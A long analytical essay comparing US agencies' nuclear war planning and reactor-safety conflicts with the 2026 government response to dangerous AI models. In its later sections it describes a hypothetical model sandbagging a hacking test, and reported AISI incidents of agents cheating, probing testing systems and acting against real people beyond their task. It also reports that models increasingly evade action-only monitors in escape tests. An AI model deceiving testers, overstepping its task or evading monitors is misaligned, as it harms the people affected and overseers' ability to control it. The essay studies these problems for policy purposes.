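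The Air Force had also changed its emphasis. A 1948 war plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities, according to a talk by the historian David Alan Rosenberg published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. During the 1950s, the Air Force increasingly stressed counterforce, which means destroying an enemy's bombers, missiles and bases before they can do more damage. Counterforce takes many accurate weapons because the targets are small and scattered, and their number grows whenever the enemy builds another base. The Air Force wanted more than 800 of its new Minuteman missiles by fiscal year 1964. Its budget authority had already risen from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to the Cato Institute (2013).

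Air Force leaders noticed that the Navy had reversed its position. In 1959 their chief of staff, Thomas White, had an assistant look for old Navy statements condemning the "inhuman and indiscriminate" bombing of cities. The assistant found none, although Time had reported similar arguments from the 1949 hearings.

### The fight over the target list

By 1960, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned strikes on only about half of the targets in American war plans. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned the other strikes, sometimes on the same targets. The services agreed that they needed better coordination but disagreed about who should provide it. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, wanted a single command that would also control the Navy's Polaris submarines.

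In *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Glenn Kent describes how the Air Force got most of what it wanted by asking for less. Kent, then a colonel, advised his superiors to leave the submarines to the Navy and propose a joint planning staff at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, headed by its commander, General Thomas Power, with an admiral as his deputy. The Navy and the Army still objected, but Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to the plan in August 1960.

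Burke told the Navy secretary that the naval officers in Omaha would have no influence. He said adding them was "like putting a little bug in a piece of plastic". Gates had assured him that the target list would be small, but Burke predicted a big one, with a "tremendous" number of weapons. He called the Air Force's leaders "smart and ruthless" and compared their methods to those of the Communists.

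When the plan was ready, the services doubted each other's equipment. The Navy and the Army thought SAC had overestimated how many bombers would reach their targets, and the Air Force wanted the plan to allow for bad weather grounding the Navy's carrier planes. To get around these arguments, Kent suggested presenting the plan only as the best use of the forces available, without claiming that it met any particular objective. Whether it would cause too much or too little destruction then became a separate question.

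Before the final meeting, Power asked the Navy and Army representatives which weapons they would assign to different targets, and he accepted every change they suggested. He could then tell Gates that nobody disputed the plan itself. Burke protested that Gates was coercing the Joint Chiefs, so Gates gave them one night to consider the plan and warned that he would side with any chief who voted yes. They all voted yes. Kent dates the vote to December 19, while a later briefing to President John F. Kennedy dates the approval to December 2.

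Kent is candid about his tactics, though he was not a neutral judge of the result. He thought a single plan clearly served the national interest, whatever the Air Force's parochial motives. But the way he presented it left no obvious point at which the plan had enough weapons, because any spare weapon was one more to assign. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records this complaint from the Pacific commander's representative, who thought the planners' methods would produce another plan that used every available weapon in the largest possible first strike.

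### The first joint plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan took effect in April 1961. According to the briefing Kennedy received that September, reproduced in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the planners cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Many were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all (a declassified SAC history gives 1,043). About 800 of the aim points were military.

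American forces would have launched 3,267 nuclear weapons, about three for each aim point, if they had at least 14 hours to prepare. Forces already on alert would have launched about 1,700 if there were almost no warning. The targets included at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). The Joint Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that a full strike would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, as Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reported.

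Eisenhower had approved a mixed list of military and urban-industrial targets in February 1960, with at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each aim point. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that the planners averaged 85 percent, and Rosenberg found that they went up to 97 percent for the first 200 aim points. These higher percentages require many more weapons. If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is 1 − 0.5<sup>n</sup>, which gives 75 percent for two weapons, 88 percent for three and 97 percent for five.

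In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), Rosenberg argued that SAC's hold on this kind of detailed planning, with little presidential control, helped produce a far larger arsenal than deterrence required. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, said much later that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson's Navy background may have biased him against SAC, but he had seen the planning firsthand.

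SAC also resisted outside checks. In August 1961, the Navy sent SAC the results of its own war game of the plan. Power thought the Navy's assumptions were unrealistic and complained that its civilian contractors might have compromised secrets, though the Navy was confident that it had compromised nothing. He stopped his own staff's manual war games and had the information from them destroyed.

### Did the weapons produce the doctrines?

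The Navy's reversal is strong evidence that an agency's tools affect its doctrine. Burke took part in both campaigns. In a 1957 internal paper, Admiral Ruthven Libby wrote that money would be better spent on missile submarines than on more B-52 bombers, which the submarines could "supplant" to a substantial degree. He denied that the Navy envied SAC, saying that the missile needed the Navy and not the other way around.

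But the Navy also had good reasons to change its mind. Radford's practical objection to the B-36 was that fighters would shoot it down, and nobody could shoot down a Polaris missile. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union could attack American air bases, which made weapons that could survive an attack more valuable. Such weapons would give a president time to think, whereas vulnerable bombers and missiles put pressure on him to launch first.

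The moral objection is harder to reconcile with finite deterrence. Burke answered that the Air Force's strategy would kill even more people because it relied on powerful weapons that exploded at ground level and spread fallout. When the Navy took its moral stand in 1949, it did not reject nuclear weapons themselves. It had argued the year before that it needed access to them, and its canceled carrier could have launched atomic bombers.

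Officials whose agencies did not buy missiles reached similar conclusions. In January 1959, Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, proposed a "finite" list of targets and a smaller, less vulnerable force. Two successive White House science advisers, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, also criticized the size of the plan or supported the Navy's general approach.

Counterforce also had independent supporters. Its advocates argued that if deterrence failed, destroying the remaining Soviet weapons would save American lives. They also doubted that a threat to destroy Soviet cities would protect American allies, since carrying it out would invite the destruction of American cities. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* defended attacks on Soviet forces as a way to limit damage, although RAND worked for the Air Force. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense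 secretary, found such arguments persuasive and rejected finite deterrence in September 1961. He did not simply follow the Air Force, since he also rejected the first-strike capability it wanted and later approved far fewer Minuteman missiles than it had requested.

In 1964, McNamara calculated that 400 weapons could kill nearly 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy almost three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number would add little. This was close to the Navy's reasoning, yet he kept a much larger force. The weapons each service owned therefore help explain which doctrine it adopted and why it so rarely accepted the other's, but not why these doctrines existed.

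### Threats, civilians and culture

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compared French, British and German military planning between the world wars to test two explanations. The first is that organizations mainly pursue their own interests, so armed forces should seldom innovate and should prefer offensive doctrines, which justify larger budgets and more independence. The second is that governments mainly respond to foreign threats, so civilian leaders should step in as danger grows and make the armed forces prepare for the war they are likely to fight.

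Posen found support for both explanations but thought foreign threats explained somewhat more. In the 1930s, leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force preferred bombers. As Germany became more dangerous, civilian ministers pushed for more fighters, which, together with radar, helped win the Battle of Britain in 1940.

In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier argued that organizational interest and foreign threats can't explain French military doctrine unless we also consider the army's culture. In 1928, France cut compulsory military service to one year, largely because politicians on the left feared that a professional army might threaten the republic. French officers believed that soldiers with so little training could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Officers with different beliefs might have planned an offensive with the same soldiers. If Kier is right, we can't predict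 an agency's doctrine from its tools without knowing what its members think those tools can do.

The first nuclear war plan partly fits Kier's view. *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (Wyrick, 2016) traces the plan to ideas about bombing that American air officers taught in the 1920s and 1930s, long before they had nuclear weapons. Wyrick argues that SAC's isolation from critics, and General Curtis LeMay's rewards for loyalty, turned those ideas into dogma. But a long-held belief in bombing can't explain the Navy's change of mind.

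Posen's emphasis on civilians also fits part of the story. During the Berlin crisis, the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) argued that the plan's basic concepts might be wrong for the crisis. The Joint Chiefs had warned that the plan was designed to run as a whole and could not be reworked quickly. Power wanted to keep the existing guidance for the next version, but McNamara got the Joint Chiefs to require five attack options, some of which avoided cities. That version took effect in August 1962 and still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, so McNamara had changed the plan's options more than its scale.

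### The remedies of 2026

The American response to dangerous AI models also matched what each agency already had. Most of the information below comes from Horizon.

| Agency | What it already had | Remedy it used or received in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Legal power over exports, used mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment | Export controls on AI models |
| NSA | Hackers and classified facilities | Early access to models and a classified test of their hacking ability |
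| Treasury | Contacts with banks, and experience sharing warnings about cyber threats | A clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Energy | Supercomputers and secure laboratories | New high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security |
| Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring programs | More cybersecurity recruits and a reserve of outside AI experts |

A match between an agency's existing tools and the policy it receives is weak evidence of rivalry between agencies. The government's personnel office, for example, received the job of hiring people, which can be explained without rivalry. Historians of the nuclear case have memos showing what each service asked for, while the public record on AI mostly shows what Trump assigned.

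Treasury is the least natural fit. The clearinghouse covers software used well beyond banking, and CISA already coordinated security guidance for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence or CISA's staff losses explain the choice of Treasury better than the department's existing tools do.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on AI testing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

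Another company had apparently warned the government that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order was about foreigners, but the American public lost access too, presumably because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reported that the results had little influence. Commerce formally made the decision, but it came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence.

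CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for demands friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views. On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small group of government-approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

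### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day. It had planned to release the model openly and had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general release as fast as it could. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default".

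On July 8, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. CAISI again played only a marginal part in the decisions to delay and then approve the model.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse. The center often criticizes Trump, but its description of the GPT-5.6 release is fair, because OpenAI waited for official approval before releasing the model fully. It is less clear that fear of export controls made OpenAI agree. The company was already working with the government and may have wanted to keep that relationship, or it may have thought a short delay was reasonable.

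### Why the government used export controls

The simplest explanation is that export controls were the only obvious legal means of compulsion ready for use on June 12. The hacking test and the voluntary framework were not due until August, and Trump's order gave no agency the power to block a model. Officials who wanted to act that weekend would probably have turned to Commerce whatever they thought of its claims to authority.

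This resembles the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy could choose only from options that large organizations had prepared. The available tool also affected what the policy covered, because export controls restrict access by nationality, while the reported problem was a weakness in the models' safeguards. Read literally, the order would have cut off a security engineer at a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal. A regulator with broader powers might have required Anthropic to fix the safeguards before anyone could use the models again.

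Legal limits don't explain why the administration gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request. Officials may have thought Anthropic's models posed a more urgent danger. They may have acted out of hostility toward the company, though the administration's allies denied this. Or the order to Anthropic may have made a second order unnecessary.

Commerce's conduct faintly resembles the Navy's reversal. In May, Commerce's supporters had warned that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests. A month later, Commerce itself took the most coercive action of the year against an AI company, and Lutnick's standing in the White House improved. But the two events involved different offices, the warning about the safeguards was new, and the president's advisers seem to have driven the decision. Commerce may have been slow to restore access because it wanted to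 keep its new power, or because the problem took time to fix.

The events of summer 2026 are therefore good evidence that existing tools limited what the government could do quickly, but little evidence that agencies promoted remedies to protect themselves. The response to the next dangerous model could be more revealing, because officials now have an alternative to export controls, a voluntary framework that they reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. If Commerce uses export controls again when the NSA and the developer could handle the problem through the framework, it will be more likely that Commerce is favoring its own tools.

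## Dangers that an agency does not measure

An agency may overlook a danger even when its officials have nothing to gain by doing so. Its staff measure what they have the training, instruments and data to measure. Their results go into plans and budgets, and officials gradually stop discussing dangers that nobody has measured.

An agency may fail to measure a danger because of self-interest or routine, and the two causes lead to different expectations. If officials ignore a danger because it threatens their budget, outsiders with other budgets should still take it into account. If the cause is routine, outsiders who borrow the agency's methods will ignore the danger too, even when considering it would help their own case. New leaders might correct a bias that comes from self-interest, but a bias that comes from routine will remain if they keep the old tests.

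In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, describes how American war planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons for decades but left out the fires that the weapons would start.

### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air, along with violent winds. Engineers measure the wave's strength as overpressure, the pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi) at sea level. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts could predict blast damage quite accurately, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004). They gave each type of target a vulnerability number for how much blast it could withstand. Planners combined this number with the weapon's size and the height of the explosion to work out how close to the target the weapon had to explode.

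Vulnerability numbers did not cover fire. A large nuclear weapon gives off enough light and heat to ignite paper, curtains and furniture across much of a city almost at once. These fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Hot air then rises over the whole burning area and draws in hurricane-force winds, which spread the flames.

Eden, the physicist Theodore Postol and Steven Starr later described what an 800-kiloton warhead would do to Manhattan. The figures below come from a copy of their article on the website of World Beyond War, an antiwar group.

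| Distance from the explosion | Blast | Heat and fire |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 mile | Crushes all structures | Ignites anything flammable in its path |
| 3 miles | Destroys houses and at least heavily damages high-rises | Over five times the heat at the edge of Hiroshima's mass fire |
| 5.35 miles | Does little structural damage to heavy buildings, but shatters windows and wrecks interior walls | Twice the heat at the edge of Hiroshima's mass fire |
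| 6–7 miles | Weaker still | About the same heat as at the edge of Hiroshima's mass fire, which could spread this far |

Blast seriously damages heavy buildings out to somewhere between 3 and 5.35 miles, while fire could destroy them as far out as 7 miles. Since area grows with the square of the distance, the fire could cover between 1.7 and 5.4 times as much ground as the blast. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which Eden cites, found a larger difference, with fire reaching two to five times as far as blast. The size of the difference depends partly on how much blast damage planners require, because a stricter standard shrinks the blast radius but not the fire radius.

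The difference between fire and blast damage also depends on the size of the bomb. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power. The area of a mass fire grows in direct proportion to that power, other things being equal, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *The awful destruction from the Los Angeles fires is minuscule* (2025). Compared with the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, a 300-kiloton weapon, a common size for modern warheads, damages about 7 times the area by blast and 20 times the area by fire. A method that ignored fire therefore became less accurate as weapons became more powerful.

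Eden's main example was a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. She calculated that the mass fire would reach 3.5 to 4.6 miles, and Lefkowitz reproduces the passage in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*. The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objected in *Book Review on Fire* that such a low explosion makes blast look weak, and that about 5,000 feet would allow a fair comparison with Hiroshima. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent much of his career on nuclear weapons effects, defended Eden's choice of height in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*. A burst at 1,500 feet would put about 140 psi on the Pentagon, which has several levels underground.

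Zimmerman's objection affects the exact ratio but not the basic point. In his original review, also titled *Whole World on Fire* (2005), he agreed that weapons above about 100 kilotons are useful mainly for starting fires, and said experts had known this since 1950.

### How wartime expertise shaped later research

Eden traces the emphasis on blast to the precision bombing doctrine that American air officers developed in the 1930s. To knock out a factory, these officers needed to know what an explosion does to walls and machines, and their specialists became good at studying this. After the war, studies of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced the emphasis. Yet *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reports that nobody had predicted the firestorms that followed the atomic bombs, and that investigators later attributed most of the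 casualties to burns.

Nuclear tests continued the pattern. Before a test in Nevada on March 17, 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so they could measure how the blast affected it. This made sense for a blast experiment, but the test taught them almost nothing about fire. According to Cunningham's review *Whole World on Fire* (2005), Postol remarked that testers worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall when the things they were testing had burned down.

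Frankel and colleagues point out that blast was also easier to predict than fire, because the calculation needs less detail about the target. Fire damage depends on what is inside the buildings and on the weather. Blast research therefore attracted more money and produced better predictions, which made blast look like the sounder basis for planning. Eden calls an organization's settled way of defining and solving problems an organizational frame.

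Some researchers close to the Air Force knew about the danger of fire. RAND concluded in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and its briefings on the subject reached President Harry Truman. But such knowledge has little effect on war plans until somebody builds it into the formulas for assigning weapons, as Eden argued in an article summarized in CISAC's *Underestimating the Consequences of Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

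### Did the omission serve the Air Force?

Planners who underestimate the damage each weapon does will ask for more weapons, so the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had a reason to leave fire out of its estimates. In 1960, while SAC was preparing the first joint war plan, Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that even the ruined facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard for damage. Burke's Navy stood to gain from a smaller plan. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had no such stake, but he thought that counting only blast might have inflated the number of weapons required, and his military assistant told SAC's commander so.

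Eden nevertheless rejects the idea that organizational interests explain the neglect of fire. When Zimmerman accused her of alleging a conspiracy, she replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued "vigorously" against that idea.

The conduct of Gerard Smith, a State Department official, supports her argument. In 1957 he wanted to show Secretary of State John Foster Dulles how much destruction SAC could cause. Smith was not responsible for buying bombers, and two years later he proposed a smaller nuclear force. Yet he measured the destruction by overpressure, as the Air Force did, even though counting fire damage would have made his warning stronger.

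Some evidence points the other way. In February 1957 John Morse, an aide to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, described a Pentagon study of the "bonus" effects that planners overlooked. The study concluded that smaller weapons could be sufficient if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed all copies. His letter mentions fallout but not fire, so it is only indirect evidence about firestorms.

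The gap probably arose from routine, because the emphasis on blast is older than nuclear weapons. Self-interest may have helped preserve it after Gates and others pointed it out.

### Was fire too unpredictable?

In a June 1961 study, the joint planning staff replied to its critics that firestorms "may or may not occur." It said they depended on too many conditions and that the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had not produced one.

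This was a respectable position at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached a similar view in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available from Atomic Archive. It estimated that about 10 percent of buildings would have a serious fire at 5 psi of overpressure, and about 2 percent at 2 psi. It said that researchers had studied mass fires intensely but still had no basis for estimating their likelihood. Zimmerman also noted that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires before the 1980s.

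Eden answers, citing Postol, that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, in a valley whose sides acted like the walls of a fireplace. More importantly, she argues, a large modern weapon starts so many fires at once that they are very likely to merge in any weather. In 1983 Brode and Richard Small concluded that fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage. If they were right, planners lacked a method partly because the government had spent decades funding research on blast. Brode later called Eden's findings arguable but "difficult to refute," though she had drawn heavily on his work.

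Uncertainty about fire was also a good reason to leave it out for some purposes but not for others. A commander who must be sure of destroying a bunker can reasonably ignore damage he can't count on. But leaving out fire misleads a president who wants to know how many people will die. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, seems to have been thinking only of the commander's problem when he canceled further research on fire in the early 1990s. He said that "fire is gravy" and that there was no particular need to measure it.

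### What the hacking benchmark leaves out

Executive Order 14409 limits the classified benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities," and a model becomes a covered frontier model only if it passes the benchmark's threshold. If the threshold were breaking into 25 of 50 flawed programs, the voluntary framework would not apply to a model that broke into only 5, even if that model could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus.

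The gap is probably smaller in practice. General-purpose models tend to improve at many skills together, so a model that knows a lot of biology will often be good at hacking too. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers also give access to "the Federal Government" rather than to the NSA alone, and the text does not limit the tests to hacking. CAISI or the Energy Department could use the 30 days for biological tests if the agencies in charge and the developer agreed.

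Specialized models are more likely to escape notice. A model trained on genetic sequences may be unable to write code. Biden's 2023 order had a separate, much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but Trump's order has nothing similar.

Other parts of the order also emphasize cybersecurity. The government and developers are to choose trusted partners partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats. It warns that gaps could arise if officials define covered models too narrowly.

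### Security and control in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems." These are the traditional goals of computer security, which are to keep secrets, prevent tampering and make sure a system works when people need it. The definition covers what people might do to an AI system but leaves out harm the system might cause. A model could meet all three goals and still help a user make a biological weapon.

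Loss of human control gets more attention. The White House memorandum defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Section 5(d) directs agencies to prioritize research on both, along with reliability and robustness. Anyone who wants to study models that evade supervision could therefore cite the memorandum in support.

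But section 5(d) sets no deadline, names no lead agency, and ties the research to available funds and "mission requirements." The related rule that systems must be controllable applies to AI that national security agencies adopt, not to models that companies release to the public. A model could therefore be too hard to control for the NSA to use and still fall below the hacking threshold for early government review.

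Trump was also concerned about who can switch a system off. Section 2(c) requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war. But if a model started to misbehave, the same rule could delay the developer, which probably understands the model best, in disabling or fixing it.

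The memorandum defines AI incident response even more narrowly, as covering "performance degradation or data loss or spillage," including malfunctions and attacks. This definition would not obviously cover a model that performed extremely well at something nobody had asked it to do, though officials could call that a malfunction.

Neither document mentions biological threats or deceptive behavior in its public text. The memorandum's classified annex may do so.

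### Who would notice other dangers

The testers most likely to notice a biological danger are CAISI, which runs unclassified biological tests, and the Energy Department's laboratories, which can do classified work. But when Trump rescinded Biden's Memorandum 25, the joint plan for classified chemical and biological testing lost its written basis, and agencies no longer had to send CAISI their results. A tester who finds a danger might have no regular way to report it to the officials who review new models.

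No US testing agency is clearly responsible for loss of control. "System autonomy" was one of CAISI's subjects under Biden, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not name it as one in 2025. The agencies that use AI might notice a problem first, for example if an NSA analyst found that a model had gone beyond its instructions, but by then the agency would already be relying on the model.

Deception is harder to find because a model that deceives its testers may get an ordinary score. Suppose a model can break into 40 of the 50 programs but recognizes the test and deliberately breaks into only 10. With a threshold of 25, the NSA would conclude that the model was not dangerous. Even an agency that cares only about hacking therefore needs to be able to detect deception.

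### What British testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a wider program. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in areas including chemistry, biology and hacking. In 2026 AISI published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It has also run large experiments on how well models persuade people.

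Some of AISI's evidence about control came from hacking tests. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. AISI reported that the model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

A more serious incident became public in August 2026. AISI had given AI agents internet access for a hacking evaluation, because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of the work by October.

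A tester interested only in hacking skill might treat such behavior as a flaw in the experiment, fix the test and run it again. The engineers in Nevada got cleaner measurements of blast by fireproofing the house, and the NSA could get cleaner hacking scores by fixing its test, but each change removes evidence of another danger. AISI kept the evidence because it also studies whether people can oversee AI systems.

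The institute tracks monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is close to the monitoring half of NSPM-11's definition of controllability. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. If the monitor detects something suspicious, it can block the action or call in a person.

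AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that frontier models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, newer models were more likely to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

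These results show that the monitoring NSPM-11 requires may become less dependable while American agencies are adopting more AI. They do not show that models would try to escape on their own, because they come partly from tests in which models were instructed to escape. CAISI may have similar findings, but outsiders can't compare them because the administration has paused CAISI's public reports.

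### Was hacking the nearest danger?

The strongest argument for a hacking benchmark is that the harm was close. Mythos had already shown how many software flaws a model could find, and other developers would soon have similar models. AISI estimates on its website that the best downloadable models match the hacking skills of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. With so little time, officials had good reason to start with hacking and to use testers who already knew how to measure it.

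This defense explains the order's priority better than its limits. The order could have given some agency a deadline to propose tests for biological threats or loss of control, but it didn't, although the three lead agencies could ask for a broader mandate. The drafters may have wanted a short order that industry would accept, or assumed that CAISI would cover the rest.

Eden's theory does not explain the benchmark's original scope very well, because she describes habits that organizations build up over decades, and Trump and his aides chose the scope within weeks of a crisis. Her theory is more useful for predicting what happens next. In a few years the NSA will have a long series of hacking scores, staff who specialize in producing them and officials who expect to see them. A new test of whether people can control a model will look crude by comparison, much as Brode's estimates of fire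 damage had to compete with blast figures that the Air Force had refined for thirty years.

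## Agencies that judge the safety of what they promote or use

An agency can measure a danger well and still have reasons not to act on the result. The Commerce Department promotes the American AI industry, while the Department of War and the NSA use AI models themselves. If one of these agencies finds a model dangerous, it may have to slow an industry it is supposed to help or give up a tool it wants.

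The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety. The armed services had a similar conflict because they judged the safety of nuclear weapons they also used. Those weapons had to work whenever a president ordered it and at no other time.

### One agency for promotion and safety

Congress set up the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 it also made the agency responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), most of the AEC's attention and money went to weapons and promotion. Walker was the historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, but he says it gave him full access to records and did not interfere with his conclusions. The AEC's weapons work also created conflicts. In 1958, for example,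 the AEC understated how far away instruments had detected an underground test. But the reactor program is the clearest case of an agency judging the safety of what it promoted.

In 1957, scientists at the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage for accidents to the $60 million that private insurers offered. In 1964, with the act's renewal approaching, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC for an updated estimate.

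Reactors had grown since the first study, which assumed a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity; the new one assumed 1,000. The Brookhaven team supposed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. They calculated that such an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. One early estimate was up to 45,000 deaths, though the team soon decided to leave casualties out.

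The AEC needed these figures to look bad enough for Congress to renew the insurance, but not so bad that the public turned against nuclear power. Officials in the division that developed reactors wanted the team to assume a milder accident. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, told his colleagues that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on cities but too large for reactor companies to bear.

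The AEC hoped that a low probability would offset the high damage. A contractor looked at about 1,500 reactor-years of experience and was 95 percent certain that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor. A simple calculation gives the same limit. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)<sup>1500</sup>, or about 5 percent. Expert judgment suggested that the true chance might be as low as one in a billion, two million times smaller, but nobody had the data to narrow the gap.

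AEC officials showed the drafts to an industry committee, which urged them to say as little as possible in public. In June 1965, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had found, but he gave no figures. David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for the new study. Palfrey had earlier argued for publishing it, but he replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

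Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program." He also gives the agency's side, which is that the worst case depended on every safeguard failing, the study contained no major technical discovery, and opponents of nuclear power would certainly have used the figures to alarm people. Those are reasons to explain the figures carefully, but they don't justify denying that a report existed. The pressure also affected officials whose job was safety. Clifford Beck, a senior regulator who led the review, proposed publishing a short summary without the damage figures and releasing the details months later.

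### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC counted on the containment building to hold the radioactivity if that system failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might not contain it in the larger reactors then on order, so preventing a meltdown became essential.

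The AEC had little experimental evidence that emergency cooling would work. The test reactor meant to provide it was years behind schedule, partly because of poor management. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the money for safety research. His superiors and the Joint Committee wanted a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes, and Shaw moved money toward it. Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The government's budget office also resisted paying for more of this research, asking why the AEC needed it for reactors it had already judged safe enough to license.

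In late 1970, researchers in Idaho drained the water through a break in a small, electrically heated model of a reactor and turned on the emergency cooling. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had only one cooling loop, which made it easier for the water to bypass the core. But nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used to approve real plants.

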